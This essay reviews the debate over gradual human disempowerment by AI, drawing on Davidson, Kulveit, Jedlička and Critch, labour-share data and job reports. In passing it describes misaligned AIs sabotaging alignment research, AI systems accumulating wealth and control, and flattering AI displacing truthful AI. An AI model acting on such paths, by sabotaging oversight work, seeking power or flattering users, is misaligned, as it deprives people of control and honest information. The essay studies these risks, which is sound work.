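Mowshowitz asks in *Dos Capital* why AIs would not own property themselves. The best investors would be AIs, so if the law let them keep what they earned, they could end up with nearly everything. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and AIs with 1%, and all wealth earns 30% a year. If people spend a third of their returns and AIs reinvest everything, AIs would own half of all wealth after about 57 years. By then people would be more than 30,000 times richer than at the start, so they would have lost a great deal of influence without becoming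 poor.

A law against AIs owning property would prevent this particular outcome. Davidson sees no reason why competition would force anyone to repeal it, since a person can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still own the business. I find no convincing reply in the discussion, though an owner who never checks what the AI is doing may not stay in control for long.

### Would aligned AI warn people?

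Davidson also argues that powerful people would see the danger coming. A few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If AI were aligned, each of them could ask a truthful superintelligence what was about to happen, learn that they were going to lose power, and agree with the others to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than a small group taking all the power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe.

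Kulveit doubts that those few dozen people are really in charge. He expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution, not the person at the top. His example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the king had a lot of say in what it collected and could spend the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now decides almost nothing.

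Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was executed, and Parliament's supporters later overthrew James II. Later kings gave up power peacefully because they knew what had happened to these two. If AI took power like that, it would look much more like the traditional takeover story. This seems a fair objection to the example, though leaders can also lose control of an institution gradually, without a fight.

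Good advice might not be enough to prevent a gradual loss of control. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that leaders might knowingly choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI act without restriction. If enough people made that choice, others would have to do the same to keep up. Leaders today also often pick bad advisers when good ones are available.

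After making his case, Davidson tried to build the best argument against it. In that argument, AI often serves its users badly but does not seek power. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling the truthful kind. People come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, partly because that belief excuses what they are already doing. Countries don't trust each other enough to slow down. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thought things were unlikely to go that far.

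He also doubts that AI would stay partly misaligned for long, because millions of AIs could work on the problem for years. If they were fairly well aligned, they would probably solve it. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, but that would be an ordinary takeover scenario. This is probably the best argument against treating gradual disempowerment as a separate danger. It is weaker if the problem is that nobody wants to buy the better-aligned AI, because research can't solve that.

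Culture might change what people want before anyone asks for a warning. Davidson expects people with money to pay for books, films and companions that are good for them. Kulveit replied that culture shapes people's wishes, and that people with very little money can influence the very rich through social media. Another commenter argued that attention works differently from wealth. Even if groups that favour human control ran only 1% of the AIs producing content, their work might be about as entertaining as everyone else's, and people might like its message better.

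### Could voters stop it?

A slow process gives people time to object. Davidson thinks people could respond much more effectively once they saw the problem developing, and could use AI to help. With a coup or an AI takeover, they might not notice until it was too late.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about how societies respond to technology. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it. The society they describe slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, though history is full of strikes, political movements and sudden changes of opinion.

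Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause a social upheaval before the AI exists. He calls this a social singularity.

*AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) describes one early response, RAISE US, a bipartisan non-profit that is starting with more than $500 million to help American workers adapt to AI. One of its founders, the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, fears that unemployment could rise enough to destabilise American democracy. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, so some of the organisations developing AI are also helping to shape the response to it.

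Kulveit and colleagues suggest resisting through compulsory human oversight, higher taxes on AI profits and better ways for citizens to take part in government. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because people will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs. A country that gave up the benefits of AI might also fall behind countries that didn't. Christiano had a similar worry, and expected reform movements to be large but badly directed.

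I think Jedlička is right that the process is far from inevitable. Governments have restricted profitable technologies before, and all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria seems to have stopped after a warning from scientists. Mirror bacteria are a weaker precedent, though, because they weren't making anybody rich, as AI is. Conflict could also make things worse, since a government that feared riots would have more reason to automate its police.

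### From powerless to extinct

People who lose control gradually might still survive. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be wealthy but no longer have much say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but who have little influence over the countries they live in.

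Absolute disempowerment could come from competition for things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the economy grows a thousandfold while people's share of income falls from 100% to 1%. They can now buy ten times as many manufactured goods. But if everyone spends the same fraction of their income on land as before, land becomes a thousand times more expensive, and people can afford only 1% of the land they had. If that fraction was a tenth and people now spent their whole income on land, they could still afford only about 9%.

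People who already own land would not have to buy it, and better farming could feed everyone from much less of it. So this becomes deadly only if owners also lose their legal protection, or if companies poison the land and water that people still have.

Critch's ending has a similar gap, because he doesn't say how the production web would use up the oxygen or how long it would take. Burning fossil fuels at today's rate would take roughly 30,000 years to use up the oxygen in the air, even if the fuel never ran out and plants stopped making oxygen. An industry a thousand times larger might do it in 30 years. That is possible in principle, but it is also an outcome described without the steps that lead to it, which critics of nanotechnology call magic. Polluting the water or taking the farmland would require much less industry.

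Davidson points out that keeping people alive would be very cheap for such a rich economy, and finds it hard to believe that people would let themselves die out without seeing it coming and trying hard to stop it. A defender of the paper replied that the rich might prefer to spend even that small amount on something else, such as digital minds they considered superior to people. He also pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and thinks this is because the governments needed those citizens.

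Opinions about the risk vary widely. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people would probably not survive for long after losing control. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain, and notes that some versions of losing control might even look like a utopia run by benevolent AI. None of them has a model for estimating the probability of death from a loss of influence.

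### Are people already losing their economic influence?

Workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

The figure depends partly on what economists count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a measure that includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. That measure is also at a record low, but still above half.

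Both figures are less alarming as evidence about AI than they look. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve official Barr said in a speech that the decline began in 2001, long before today's AI. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts labor's share at 63.9% at the start of 2000 and 53.7% at the start of 2026. At the average pace since 2000, the share would take about a century to fall to 10%. At the pace of the second quarter of 2026, it would take about 12 years. One quarter is far too little data to tell which pace will continue.

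The labour share also measures who earns the money rather than who makes the decisions. Most income that does not go to workers still goes to human shareholders, landlords and business owners, as Davidson would expect. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want economists to measure AI's share of the economy separately from those of labour and capital.

Office jobs may be a better place to look for early effects. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The report found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs.

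The report points to AI as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring just after the pandemic could also explain some of the gap, and 1.5 million is only about 1% of American jobs. The growth elsewhere suggests employers still need plenty of people. If AI did cause the gap, though, slower hiring would fit a gradual process, and it is easier to miss than mass layoffs.

Other research only partly fits this account. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. In the occupations where people used AI most, real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023, but the study found no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid workers lost most, while there was no significant effect on top earners. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from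 the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, though about 11 million workers may need to change occupation.

AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. This is good evidence that companies will hand over skilled work quickly once AI does it well enough, but much weaker evidence that people there have lost control. Someone who writes 5% of the code may still make every important decision, or may be approving changes they no longer understand. It would be more useful to know how many major decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision, two of the things Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring.

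### AI that can replace nearly everyone

All this evidence comes from a world in which people are still essential. The argument for gradual disempowerment assumes AI that can replace them in nearly every role, including mining, policing, repairing power lines and running companies. If AI were excellent at office work but needed people for everything else, people would still have a great deal of bargaining power.

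Kulveit and colleagues illustrate gradual loss of control with a simple economic model. As AI takes over the first tasks, wages rise, because the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. Wages collapse only when few such tasks are left, shortly before AI can do everything. People might feel better off for most of the process, so rising wages would not reliably show that they were safe. Even if AI still needed people for a few tasks, that might not protect everyone. If it needed only ten thousand engineers, those engineers could demand almost anything, but they might not use that power to help everyone else.

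The argument could hold even if the robots and factories took decades to build, since nobody has to build them in secret. But it also depends on competition staying stronger than any agreement to limit it, and on people being unable to take back control once they see what they have lost. These are political assumptions, and a superintelligence's engineering skill would not make them true. If people kept the legal right to switch off AI systems, and enough police and soldiers willing to enforce it, they could still reverse the process after most people had stopped working.
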